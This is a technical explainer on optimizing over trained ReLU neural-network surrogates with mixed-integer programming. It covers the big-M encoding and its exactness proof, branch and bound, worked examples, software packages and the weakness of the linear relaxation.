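# Optimizing over ReLU neural-network surrogates with mixed-integer programming: the exact encoding and when it stays tractable

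## What is a neural-network surrogate, and what does it take to optimize over one?

A surrogate is a fitted model that stands in for a function that is unknown, hard to optimize, or takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Engineers and planners use surrogates when they want the best input to a process but have no formula for it that optimization software could use. They collect examples of inputs and their outputs, fit a model to them, and then search the model for its best input. Neural networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, are a popular choice of model, partly because they fit complicated data well and partly because a solver can find the best input to a small network and prove that no better one exists.

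Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, studied an offshore oil field where eight wells on the seabed send a mixture of oil, gas and water up to a platform through two risers, which are pipelines from the seabed to the surface. To produce as much oil as possible, the operator chooses which riser each well feeds, whether each well flows at all, and the pressures. Most of the relations are simple algebra. For example, whatever flows into a junction must flow out of it, and a well can feed only one riser at a time. The exceptions are one relation for each well, whose oil flow depends on the pressure in a way that has no convenient formula, and one for each riser, where the pressure at the top depends on the three flow rates and the pressure at the bottom. A simulator of multiphase flow can compute these ten relations, but it returns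 only values, not formulas an optimizer could use. Grimstad and Andersson therefore ran the simulator at 50 points for each well and 4,000 points for each riser, trained a small network on each set of results, and used the ten networks in the optimization problem in place of the simulator. On average, the networks' outputs differed from the simulator's by less than 1%.

The older way to use such samples is to interpolate between them, dividing the input space into small simplices with the sample points as corners. In the same study, interpolation on this field produced a program with 718,656 continuous variables, compared with 1,146 for the version with networks. The solver ran out of memory on the interpolation program before it found a workable plan.

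A surrogate can be fitted to recorded data instead of a simulator's output, as Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) do in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*. One of their examples is a diet that has to be palatable. Nobody can write palatability as a function of the quantities of each food, but a model can learn it from people's ratings of diets. Another is a chemotherapy regimen with a limit on toxicity, where the only evidence is what happened to earlier patients. A surrogate can also be useful when an accurate formula exists but is so awkward that a simpler approximation solves much faster.

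### The network as formulas

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, and each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers arriving from the layer before and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The ReLU then passes a positive pre-activation through unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. For an input vector $x$ and a network with $K$ hidden layers, the whole computation is

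$$h^{(0)} = x$$

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = \max(0, z^{(k)}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

$$y = W^{(K+1)} h^{(K)} + b^{(K+1)}$$

Here $z^{(k)}$ holds the pre-activations of layer $k$, $h^{(k)}$ its outputs, the matrix $W^{(k)}$ its weights and the vector $b^{(k)}$ its biases. The bracketed superscripts are layer numbers, not powers, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The last line has no ReLU, so the output $y$ can be negative. One of the riser networks had four inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and one output, for a total of 2,851 weights and biases.

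A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to draw in the head:

$$y = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1)$$

For negative $x$, both neurons and the network output zero. Between 0 and 1 only the first neuron is on, and $y$ rises with slope 1. Beyond 1 both are on, and $y$ falls with slope −1, so the graph peaks at $x = 1$, where $y = 1$. Larger ReLU networks are also made of linear pieces that join without jumps, but in more dimensions. Which neurons are on determines the piece an input falls on.

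### Training a network and optimizing over it

Two optimization problems are involved, and they are easy to confuse because both concern the same formulas. In training, the examples $(x_i, y_i)$ are constants and the weights and biases are the unknowns. Training software looks for values that make the average squared error

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(F(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

small, where $F$ is the network as a function of its input, often with an added penalty that discourages large weights. It does this by gradient descent, moving all the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error.

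*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) distinguishes training a network, where $W$ and $b$ are the unknowns, from optimizing over the trained network, where they are constants and the input is the unknown. During training, the second layer multiplies unknown weights by outputs that themselves depend on unknown weights. Fixing the weights changes what a solver can do, because every weighted sum becomes linear in the remaining variables and the ReLU is the only nonlinear step left.

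It also means that the size of the optimization problem depends only on the size of the trained model, not on the effort spent training it, as Maragno and colleagues observe. Training on four thousand samples or four million gives a program of the same size, provided the network has the same layers. That is why the networks fared so much better on the oil field than interpolation, which made the program larger with every sample point.

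The general problem, close to the form that Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025), in *MathOptAI.jl*, use for their software library for embedding trained models, is

$$\min_{x,\,y} \; f(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x, y) \le 0, \quad y = F(x), \quad x \in X$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ have explicit formulas. The set $X$ contains the inputs the user allows. For an exact solution it has to be bounded, typically by lower and upper limits on each input. Maximizing is the same problem with the sign of $f$ reversed.

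The surrogate can be in the objective, in which case $f(x, y)$ may be just $y$ and the goal is to find the input with the lowest predicted cost. It can also be in a constraint, for example one that keeps predicted toxicity below a threshold while the objective is something else. In the oil field, the objective is the total oil flow, which involves no network, and the ten networks are all equations that a plan has to satisfy. Some problems have surrogates in both places. For example, Grimstad and Andersson also tested their method on problems that minimize one network while a second network must equal a given number.

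### Linear programs, whole numbers and branch and bound

A linear program is an optimization problem with a linear objective, linear constraints, and variables that may take fractional values. Solvers reliably handle very large linear programs. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. The most useful whole-number variables take only the values 0 and 1, because they can represent yes-or-no choices, such as whether a well feeds a particular riser. A ReLU neuron is also either on or off, so the equation $y = F(x)$ can be written as part of a MILP using one 0-1 variable for each neuron.

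How a solver deals with whole numbers is easiest to follow on a problem with no network in it. Wu (2026), in *Integer Programming*, a lecture for a transportation course at MIT, uses this one, with the variables renamed:

$$\max \; 5p + 8q \quad \text{subject to} \quad p + q \le 6, \quad 5p + 9q \le 45, \quad p, q \ge 0 \text{ and whole}$$

Dropping the words "and whole" leaves a linear program, called the LP relaxation. Its optimum is $p = 2.25$, $q = 3.75$, with value 41.25. The relaxation allows every point that the original problem allows, so the true optimum can't be worth more than 41.25. The relaxed solution doesn't make the true optimum obvious, though. Rounding it to $p = 2$, $q = 4$ breaks the second constraint, since 10 + 36 is 46. The nearest whole-number point that satisfies both constraints is $p = 2$, $q = 3$, worth 34, while the true optimum is worth 40 and is farther from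 the relaxed solution.

Branch and bound finds a whole-number solution by splitting the problem. Since $q$ must be a whole number, either $q \le 3$ or $q \ge 4$. The solver can treat these cases as separate problems, solve the relaxation of each, and split again where the result is still fractional.

| Case | Added restrictions | Optimum of the relaxation | Value | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
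| Start | none | $p = 2.25$, $q = 3.75$ | 41.25 | split on $q$ |
| A | $q \le 3$ | $p = 3$, $q = 3$ | 39 | whole numbers: best solution so far |
| B | $q \ge 4$ | $p = 1.8$, $q = 4$ | 41 | split on $p$ |
| C | $q \ge 4$, $p \ge 2$ | none exists | – | discard |
| D | $q \ge 4$, $p \le 1$ | $p = 1$, $q = 4.44$ | 40.56 | split on $q$ |
| E | $q = 4$, $p \le 1$ | $p = 1$, $q = 4$ | 37 | whole numbers, but worse than 39 |
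| F | $q \ge 5$, $p \le 1$ | $p = 0$, $q = 5$ | 40 | whole numbers: new best, and optimal |

A case needs no further splitting if its relaxation has no solution, as in C, or has a whole-number solution, as in A, E and F. The solver can also drop a case if its relaxation is worth no more than the best whole-number solution found so far, and in large problems it closes many cases this way. Suppose A's relaxation had instead given a fractional solution worth 39.5. Once the solver had found the solution worth 40, it could have dropped A without splitting it, since nothing in A could be worth more than 39.5.

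The search therefore tracks the value of the best solution found and the best bound, which is the highest value that any open case might still hold. The difference between them is the optimality gap. After case D the best solution is worth 39 and the bound is 40.56, so the gap is 1.56. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, divides the gap by the value of the best solution, according to its help page *What is the MIPGap*, which gives 4% here. A user who had asked for a gap of 5% would get the solution worth 39 at this point, with a correct guarantee that no solution beats it by more than 4%. The optimum beats it by about 2.6%. At the end of the table the two values are equal, which proves that the solution is optimal. In practice solvers stop at a gap slightly above zero, and Gurobi's default tolerance is 0.01%, according to its *MIPGap* manual page.

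The procedure is the same with 0-1 variables. The relaxation lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, and a split sets one variable to 0 in one case and to 1 in the other. The number of possible cases doubles with each variable. The oil-field problem has 536 such variables, 16 for routing the wells and 520 for the neurons of the ten networks. That makes more than $10^{161}$ combinations, so a solver can finish only if its bounds are good enough to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

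### What a proof adds, and what counts as tractable

Other methods look for a good input with much less computation. Gradient ascent, for example, starts at one input and keeps moving uphill. On the two-neuron network above, it reaches the peak at 1 if it starts at $x = 0.5$. If it starts at $x = -0.5$, where the slope is zero, it stays there and returns an output of 0. Restarting from other points would fix this case, and practical methods do restart, but the surface of a large network has many local peaks. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents gradient-based search as a way to find good solutions in limited time, without solving the problem exactly. The search gives no upper bound, so a user who stops it after an hour knows the value of the best point found but not how much better the optimum could be.

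That is sometimes all the user needs, but sometimes it's useless, most clearly in verification, which asks whether any small change to an image can make a classifier prefer a wrong label. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write this as maximizing the wrong label's score minus the right one's over all images within a set distance of the original. If the maximum is negative, no image within that distance makes the classifier prefer the wrong label. A local search that fails to find a positive value doesn't prove this, because it may have missed one.

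The case for proving optimality is less clear-cut when the surrogate is part of a planning problem. With a proof, the planner knows when to stop searching and can compare field layouts fairly, because a difference between their best plans can't be due to where each search began. But the proof is often the slow part. As Gurobi points out, a solver may find the best solution early and spend the rest of its time proving it optimal. In one oil-field run, the solver stopped at the one-hour limit with a plan worth 1.2864 and a gap of 7.5%. Other runs, with a tighter version of the same encoding, proved that 1.2864 was optimal, so the first run had found the best plan without proving it. The proof applies only to the network, and whether the plan is also best for the real wells depends on how well the network fits near the chosen point.

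A proof also requires the solver to have the network written out as constraints. Dowson and colleagues describe an alternative in which the solver only queries the network for values and derivatives. This works for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters because the number of variables doesn't depend on what is inside the network. But global solvers can't use it, since they need the constraints, and the answer comes without a bound. Exact encodings provide those constraints but add many 0-1 variables, which *DCEmbed* (Christianson, 2026) gives as the reason that problems with embedded networks can take too much computation to solve.

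A problem is tractable, as the term is used here, if a solver can find a solution and prove it optimal to within a stated gap in the time available. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, but solvers finish many instances in seconds. Tractability therefore depends on the deadline as much as on the network. Grimstad and Andersson took an hour as the practical limit for planning production on the oil field. A controller that has to optimize over a learned value function before each action may have a fraction of a second, so a network that is tractable for the planner can be intractable for the controller.

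## How does a ReLU network become a mixed-integer program, and why is the result exact?

The standard encoding of a ReLU network gives each neuron a 0-1 variable and a few linear inequalities that make the variable match the neuron's state, active or inactive. This works because the whole network is linear once every neuron's state is fixed.

### A network made of linear pieces

An activation pattern is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Once the pattern is settled, the ReLU in layer $k$ does the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$ that has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A network with two hidden layers becomes

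$$y = W^{(3)} D^{(2)} \left( W^{(2)} D^{(1)} \left( W^{(1)} x + b^{(1)} \right) + b^{(2)} \right) + b^{(3)}$$

This multiplies out to $y = Tx + t$ for some matrix $T$ and vector $t$, so under a single pattern the whole network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

The inputs that produce a given pattern form a polyhedron, which is a set described by finitely many linear inequalities. Each neuron in the first layer contributes one linear inequality in $x$, which requires its pre-activation to be at least zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off. With the pattern fixed, the first layer's outputs are affine in $x$, so each neuron in the second layer also contributes a linear inequality in $x$, and the same holds for later layers. This polyhedron is a linear region of the network.

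Neighbouring regions overlap at their shared boundary, where some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. Both regions' formulas give the same output there, so the overlap causes no error. It also lets us define the regions without strict inequalities such as $z > 0$, which a linear program can't handle.

Some activation patterns do not occur for any input. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two input variables and three neurons in one layer. Each neuron splits the plane along a line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight patterns never occurs. In a deeper network, the dividing lines of later layers bend where they cross those of earlier ones.

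The graph of the network is the set of all pairs $(x, F(x))$ with $x$ in the allowed set $X$. If $X$ is a polyhedron, such as a box given by lower and upper limits on each input, then the graph is a union of finitely many polyhedra, one for each region. In principle, one could solve a linear program on each piece and keep the best answer, but a network with 100 hidden neurons, like those that modeled the risers in the oil field, has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, activation patterns, too many to check which have empty regions. The 0-1 encoding describes all the pieces without listing them.

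### One neuron as four inequalities

A ReLU neuron with pre-activation $z$ has output $h = \max(0, z)$. Suppose that $L \le z \le U$ for every allowed input, with $L < 0 < U$. We need linear constraints on $z$, $h$ and a 0-1 variable $a$ that hold exactly when $h = \max(0, z)$.

Two constraints are true in either state: $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$. They stop $h$ from being too small. An upper limit has to stop it from being too large, and the right limit depends on the state, since it is $z$ when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The trick is to write down both limits and add to each a term that raises it out of the way when it shouldn't apply:

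$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z - L(1 - a), \qquad h \le U a, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $a = 1$, the third constraint becomes $h \le z$. Together with $h \ge z$, this gives $h = z$, and $h \ge 0$ then means $z$ can't be negative. The fourth constraint becomes $h \le U$, which is always true.

With $a = 0$, the fourth constraint becomes $h \le 0$, so $h = 0$, and $h \ge z$ then gives $z \le 0$. The third constraint becomes $0 \le z - L$, which always holds because $z$ is never below $L$.

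Practitioners call this the big-M encoding, after the usual letter for a large constant that switches a constraint off. The constants $L$ and $U$ must be valid bounds on $z$. If $U$ is smaller than a value that $z$ can reach, the constraints exclude inputs that the network accepts, and the solver may miss the best one. Bounds that are looser than necessary, such as −1,000 and 1,000 instead of −1 and 3, leave the set of solutions unchanged but usually make the solver much slower. If $L \ge 0$, the neuron is always on and the constraints reduce to $h = z$. If $U \le 0$, it is always off and they reduce to $h = 0$. In both cases the neuron is called stable and needs no 0-1 variable.

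Many papers write the same encoding with a second variable, $s = h - z$, which measures how far the pre-activation is below zero:

$$z = h - s, \qquad h, s \ge 0, \qquad h \le U a, \qquad s \le -L(1 - a)$$

*Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) starts from this equation and uses it to show why the 0-1 variable is necessary. If $h$ and $s$ satisfy the equation, so do $h + \delta$ and $s + \delta$ for any positive $\delta$, so without the 0-1 variable a neuron could output any number above the correct one. Penalizing large values of $h + s$ in the objective would remove the ambiguity, but it would also favour inputs that keep pre-activations close to zero, which changes the problem. Papers differ on which value means that the neuron is on, and in Fischetti and Jo's version 1 means that it is off.

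### Proof for the whole network

The program for a complete network contains these inequalities for every hidden neuron, the equations that compute each layer's pre-activations from the previous layer's outputs, the equation for $y$, and the limits on $x$. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) call such a program valid if dropping the helper variables from its feasible points leaves exactly the graph of the function, as pairs $(x, y)$.

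Every pair $(x, F(x))$ extends to a feasible solution of the program. The values of $z$ and $h$ come from running the network on $x$, and $a$ is 1 wherever $z$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. These values satisfy all the constraints because $L \le z \le U$ for every neuron.

No other pair satisfies it. Fix an input $x$. The equations determine the pre-activations of the first layer. For each neuron there are three possibilities:

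- If $z > 0$, then $a = 0$ is impossible, since it would require $h \le 0$ while $h \ge z > 0$. So $a = 1$ and $h = z$.
- If $z < 0$, then $a = 1$ is impossible, since it would require $h \le z < 0$ while $h \ge 0$. So $a = 0$ and $h = 0$.
- If $z = 0$, both values of $a$ are possible, and both give $h = 0$.

In all three cases, $h = \max(0, z)$. The first layer's outputs therefore have only one possible value, so the second layer's pre-activations do too, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output $y = F(x)$. Only $a$ can still vary, for a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero, and it has no effect on the output.

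The program contains all the network's input-output pairs and no others, so its best solution gives the best input to the network, whatever objective and further constraints the user places on $x$ and $y$.

Fischetti and Jo conclude from the first half of the proof that any allowed input, even a random one, gives a complete solution after one run of the network. A fast method such as gradient ascent can therefore provide a good starting solution for the solver. In many other programs with big-M constraints, finding any solution at all can be hard. A random choice of the 0-1 variables may not give a solution, because it may be a pattern that no input produces. If the problem also constrains the output, an allowed input is no longer guaranteed to give a solution.

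### A worked example

The two-neuron network in the previous section can also be written with the factor 2 inside the second neuron:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, 2x - 2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Let $x$ lie between −1 and 3. The first pre-activation, $z_1 = x$, then runs from −1 to 3, and the second, $z_2 = 2x - 2$, runs from −4 to 4. These ranges supply the constants, and the program that finds the network's highest output is

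$$
\begin{aligned}
\max \quad & y \\
\text{subject to} \quad & -1 \le x \le 3 \\
& z_1 = x, \qquad z_2 = 2x - 2, \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 \\
& h_1 \ge 0, \quad h_1 \ge z_1, \quad h_1 \le z_1 + (1 - a_1), \quad h_1 \le 3a_1 \\
& h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge z_2, \quad h_2 \le z_2 + 4(1 - a_2), \quad h_2 \le 4a_2 \\
& a_1, a_2 \in \{0, 1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

With only two 0-1 variables, it is easy to go through every case.

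| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Inputs that fit | Output | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $-1 \le x \le 0$ | $y = 0$ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | $0 \le x \le 1$ | $y = x$ | 1, at $x = 1$ |
| 0 | 1 | none, since $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 1$ conflict | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | $1 \le x \le 3$ | $y = 2 - x$ | 1, at $x = 1$ |

The maximum is 1, at $x = 1$. It appears in two rows because the second pre-activation is zero there, so $a_2$ may take either value.

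For example, if we fix $x = 2$, then $z_1 = 2$, and $a_1 = 0$ would require $h_1$ to be both at least 2 and at most 0. So $a_1 = 1$ and $h_1 = 2$. The second neuron also has pre-activation 2, so $a_2 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$ for the same reason. The program's output is therefore 0, the same as the network's.

The second neuron doesn't need its switch for this objective. A larger $h_2$ lowers $y$, so maximizing $y$ already pushes $h_2$ down to the larger of 0 and $z_2$, which is the correct value. The first neuron does need its switch, because without upper limits on $h_1$, the solver could raise $y$ without limit.

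### The size of the program and the need for input bounds

Each unstable neuron adds one binary variable, two continuous variables and a fixed number of constraints, so the program grows linearly with the number of neurons. For a riser network, the program has 100 binary variables and 205 continuous ones: the four inputs, the output, and a $z$ and an $h$ for each hidden neuron. It has 101 equations and 300 inequalities, not counting the input bounds and the constraints $h \ge 0$.

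The solver has more work than the number of constraints suggests, because a trained network is usually dense, meaning almost every neuron has a nonzero weight for every output of the previous layer. The 101 equations of the riser network contain 2,750 weights. Software can eliminate 100 variables by substituting the weighted sum for $z$, but each hidden neuron's weights then appear in two inequalities.

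The constants $L$ and $U$ exist only if the pre-activations are bounded, which requires bounds on the inputs. Mixed-integer linear encodings without big-M constraints share this requirement. Fixing the 0-1 variables in any mixed-integer linear program leaves a polyhedron, and changing their values shifts its sides without turning them. So if the polyhedron for one choice is unbounded in some direction, every nonempty polyhedron given by another choice is unbounded in that direction too.

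A program with 0-1 variables cannot represent a ReLU without a bound on the input. For positive inputs, the ReLU's graph extends forever in the direction (1, 1). Finitely many polyhedra have to cover that half-line, so at least one of them extends forever in this direction, and therefore all of them do. But the graph also contains the point (−5, 0), and one step in the direction (1, 1) from there leads to (−4, 1), which isn't on the graph because the ReLU of −4 is 0. This is partly why Anderson and colleagues assume bounded inputs.

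In applications, the bounds are usually easy to find because the inputs have known limits. Pixels have a fixed range, valves and pumps have physical limits, and a surrogate should not be trusted outside the range of its training data. Software can compute valid values of $L$ and $U$ by passing these input ranges through the network layer by layer, and slower methods give tighter values.

### What "exact" covers

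The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a solver accepts a 0-1 variable that is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. Suppose the tolerance is 0.00001 and $U$ is 10,000. A neuron with $a = 0.00001$ then counts as off, but the constraint $h \le Ua$ allows it to output up to 0.1. With $U = 10$, the limit is 0.0001. Moderate constants therefore improve accuracy as well as speed.

The encoding is also exact only for the network, not for the system the network approximates. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) optimized a network trained on engine simulations and at first got a design with negative predicted emissions.

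### Other layers and activations

The same approach works for every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. The table gives exact encodings of the common ones, with $z$, $h$, $L$, $U$ and $a$ defined as before.

| Operation | Exact linear version | 0-1 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU: $z$ if positive, otherwise $\varepsilon z$ for a small fixed $\varepsilon$ | $h \ge z$, $h \ge \varepsilon z$, $h \le z - (1-\varepsilon)L(1-a)$, $h \le \varepsilon z + (1-\varepsilon)Ua$ | 1 |
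| Clipped ReLU: a ReLU that levels off at $c$ | $\max(0, z) - \max(0, z - c)$, which is two ordinary ReLUs | 2 |
| Max pooling and maxout: the largest of $u_1, \dots, u_t$ | $h \ge u_i$ and $h \le u_i + M_i(1 - a_i)$ for each $i$, with $a_1 + \dots + a_t = 1$ | $t$ |
| Average pooling | already linear | 0 |
| Convolution | already linear | 0 |

For max pooling, $M_i$ must be at least the largest amount by which another entry can exceed $u_i$. Exactly one $a_i$ equals 1, and $h$ must equal the corresponding $u_i$.

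A convolution applies one small set of weights across an image. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels with many weights equal to zero, so only the ReLUs that follow need binary variables. A single 3 by 3 filter has only ten parameters, including its bias, but applying it at every position in a 28 by 28 image produces 676 outputs, and putting a ReLU on each could add as many as 676 binary variables. Counting parameters can therefore badly underestimate how hard a convolutional network is to encode.

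The sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softmax functions are curved, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces them exactly. One option is to replace each curve with short straight segments. The program is then exact for the altered network, but a closer approximation needs more segments and usually more 0-1 variables. Another option is to keep the curves as nonlinear constraints. *OMLT* (Ceccon, Jalving and colleagues, 2022), a software package, does this for sigmoid, tanh and softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU. This requires a nonlinear solver instead of a mixed-integer linear one, and that solver has to split the ranges of continuous variables to prove optimality.

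A curved function in the last layer is often harmless, however. Softmax turns a classifier's final scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$ into probabilities by dividing each $e^{v_i}$ by the sum of all of them. Suppose the problem requires class $l$ to be at least $\alpha$ times as probable as class $i$. The sums cancel, as Yang and colleagues note, and the requirement becomes

$$e^{v_l - v_i} \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v_l \ge v_i + \log \alpha$$

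which is linear. A sigmoid on a single output works the same way. Requiring a predicted probability of at least 0.9 means requiring the score before the sigmoid to be at least $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The trick doesn't extend to every requirement. Asking that one softmax probability out of several be at least 0.9 gives a constraint on a sum of exponentials, which is convex but not linear.

### Other ways to write the on/off choice

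Several alternatives to big-M constraints could work in the version with $h$ and $s$, because they only have to ensure that at least one of the two variables is zero.

Indicator constraints state this as logic, with one requiring that if $a = 1$ then $s = 0$, and another that if $a = 0$ then $h = 0$. Modern solvers accept them, so the user doesn't have to supply $L$ and $U$. The solver either converts them to big-M constraints, using bounds it computes itself, or enforces them as it branches. Fischetti and Jo used indicator constraints and found that the solver's own bounds could be rather inaccurate.

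An SOS1 (special ordered set of type 1) constraint allows at most one variable in a list to be nonzero. Here the list is $h$ and $s$, and the solver branches by setting one or the other to zero. According to Dowson and colleagues, the open-source solver HiGHS does not support SOS1 constraints, and the modelling language JuMP converts the constraint into an ordinary mixed-integer one, provided the inputs are bounded.

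A complementarity constraint requires $h \cdot s = 0$ and uses no 0-1 variable. The product makes the problem nonconvex, and the nonlinear solvers usually used for it stop at a local optimum. Yang and colleagues compared this version with the big-M one on their engine problem, which plans a drive of 1,500 seconds and needs a copy of the network for each time step. With one hidden layer of 16 neurons and one-second steps, the big-M version has 24,000 0-1 variables. They therefore also tried coarser steps, but within three hours the solver CPLEX proved optimality only for the smallest problems. For most networks with three or five hidden layers, it found no feasible plan, because the engine must also deliver a prescribed torque and not every input does. The complementarity version always gave a local optimum within three hours, although some were up to 10% worse than the best known solution.

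All of these alternatives still need bounds when the user wants a proof. If a solver drops the requirement that $h$ or $s$ be zero, nothing limits $h$ from above, and the relaxation in the worked example has no finite optimum. Big-M constraints include upper limits from the start, whereas with the alternatives the solver must get them some other way. Fischetti and Jo, and Grimstad and Andersson, warn that the indicator and complementarity versions tend to be very hard for solvers.

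### From sewers to software

The encoding is older than its use on neural networks. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) traces the first detailed comparison of solution methods to a 2014 study of sewage overflow by Joseph-Duran and colleagues. Overflow is the larger of zero and the amount by which the flow exceeds the system's capacity, which is the same function as a ReLU. In that study, a branching method designed for the problem beat both the standard mixed-integer model and a smooth approximation of the function.

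In 2017, researchers began using the approach to verify neural networks. Huchette and colleagues name Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), Fischetti and Jo (preprint December 2017, journal 2018), and Tjeng and colleagues (2019) among the early papers. The approach appealed to researchers because it never wrongly certifies a network and, given enough time, always reaches an answer. Fischetti and Jo say that others had independently proposed a similar model to count linear regions.

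In their main experiment, they looked for the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that would make a network classify it as a particular wrong digit. They added a few linear constraints to require the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% higher than every other score. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. On the smallest network, with 24 hidden neurons, finding a provably smallest change took about a second on a laptop.

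Several packages read a trained network, create these variables and constraints automatically, and return the input and output variables for the user to connect to the rest of the problem. Dowson and colleagues compare five of them, including their own, MathOptAI.jl.

| Package | Language | Solvers | Convolution layers | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMLT | Python | many | yes | yes |
| gurobi-machinelearning | Python | Gurobi | no | no |
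| PySCIPOpt-ML | Python | SCIP | no | yes |
| GAMSPy | Python | many | yes | yes |
| MathOptAI.jl | Julia | many | yes | yes |

All five are open source, but gurobi-machinelearning and GAMSPy depend on software that requires a commercial licence. Their defaults also differ. MathOptAI.jl, for example, treats a ReLU as a nonlinear function unless the user asks for another formulation. In OMLT, changing the formulation takes one line of code. Ceccon and colleagues report that one of their example networks has 248 constraints in the complementarity formulation, 308 in the big-M formulation, and 428 in a tighter formulation that splits each neuron's weighted sum into parts.

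The user may have to supply input limits and scaling that are missing from a saved network file. Big-M constraints require the limits. The scaling matters because networks usually train on inputs shifted and scaled to a standard range. A pressure of 60 bar might enter the network as 0.4, and the program needs the linear equation that converts one into the other. A quick way to catch a scaling mistake or a tolerance that is too loose is to run the solver's best input through the original network, with the original scaling, and compare the result with the solver's output.

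## Why is the linear relaxation weak, and can a better formulation tighten it?

The encoding is exact only when every binary variable is 0 or 1. The LP relaxation also allows fractional values, which can let a neuron output more than its ReLU would. This makes the bound too optimistic, so the solver must branch more. Other formulations have the same integer solutions and a tighter relaxation, but they need more variables or constraints.

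### What the relaxation allows for one neuron

The big-M encoding puts two upper limits on the output of an unstable neuron, $h \le z - L(1-a)$ and $h \le Ua$. Multiply the first by $U$ and the second by $-L$, which are both positive, and add the results. The terms containing $a$ cancel, leaving

$$h \le \frac{U(z - L)}{U - L}$$

This relaxed-ReLU inequality, together with $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, describes everything the relaxation allows, because any $z$ and $h$ that satisfy all three also satisfy both big-M limits with $a = h/U$. On a plot of $h$ against $z$, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners $(L, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(U, U)$. The ReLU's graph follows two sides, and the third side is the line from $(L, 0)$ to $(U, U)$.

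For a neuron with $L = -1$ and $U = 3$, the limit is $h \le 3(z+1)/4$:

| Pre-activation $z$ | True output | Largest relaxed output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

With bounds $L = -1$ and $U = 3$, a neuron at $z = -0.5$ should output 0, but the relaxation lets it output 0.375 by setting $a$ to 0.125. The excess is largest at $z = 0$, where it equals $-UL/(U-L)$, or 0.75 here. With bounds of −1,000 and 1,000, it would be 500. Computing tighter bounds before the search shrinks the relaxation's triangular region, and Tsay trains networks with the relaxation in mind.

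For given bounds, no linear description of $z$ and $h$ alone can be tighter than the triangle, because the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. Any linear inequalities that hold at both $(L, 0)$ and $(U, U)$ also hold on the line segment between them. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the relaxed big-M encoding of one neuron yields exactly this triangle.

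### The bound on the example network

The example network computes $y = h_1 - h_2$, with pre-activations $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = 2x - 2$ and with $x$ between −1 and 3. The first neuron has the bounds in the table, so the relaxation allows $h_1$ to be as large as $3(x+1)/4$. Maximizing $y$ already gives $h_2$ its correct value, so for each $x$ the largest relaxed output is

$$\frac{3(x+1)}{4} - \max(0, 2x - 2)$$

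The relaxation's upper bound rises with slope 0.75 up to $x = 1$ and then falls with slope −1.25. Its maximum is 1.5, at $x = 1$ with $a_1 = 0.5$, while the true maximum is 1.

Branching on $a_1$ closes the gap in this example. With $a_1 = 0$ the output can't exceed 0, and with $a_1 = 1$ the relaxation of the first neuron is exact and the maximum is 1. In a deep network, however, an overestimated output in one layer enters the weighted sums of the next, where the relaxation adds more error.

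### A neuron with two inputs

The triangle is the best description of a ReLU as a function of its pre-activation, but most neurons have many inputs, and the pre-activation is only their weighted sum. Anderson and colleagues show what this loses with the neuron $h = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The pre-activation runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the relaxed-ReLU inequality becomes

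$$h \le \frac{0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5 + 1.5)}{2} = 0.25\,(x_1 + x_2)$$

At the point (1, 0) it allows an output of 0.25, although the pre-activation there is −0.5 and the true output is 0.

Two other inequalities, $h \le 0.5x_1$ and $h \le 0.5x_2$, also hold for every input. The second holds because $x_1$ is at most 1, so the pre-activation is at most $x_2 - 0.5$, which is never more than $0.5x_2$. At (1, 0), the second inequality forces the output to 0. The big-M limit is the average of these two inequalities, so it is weaker than the pair.

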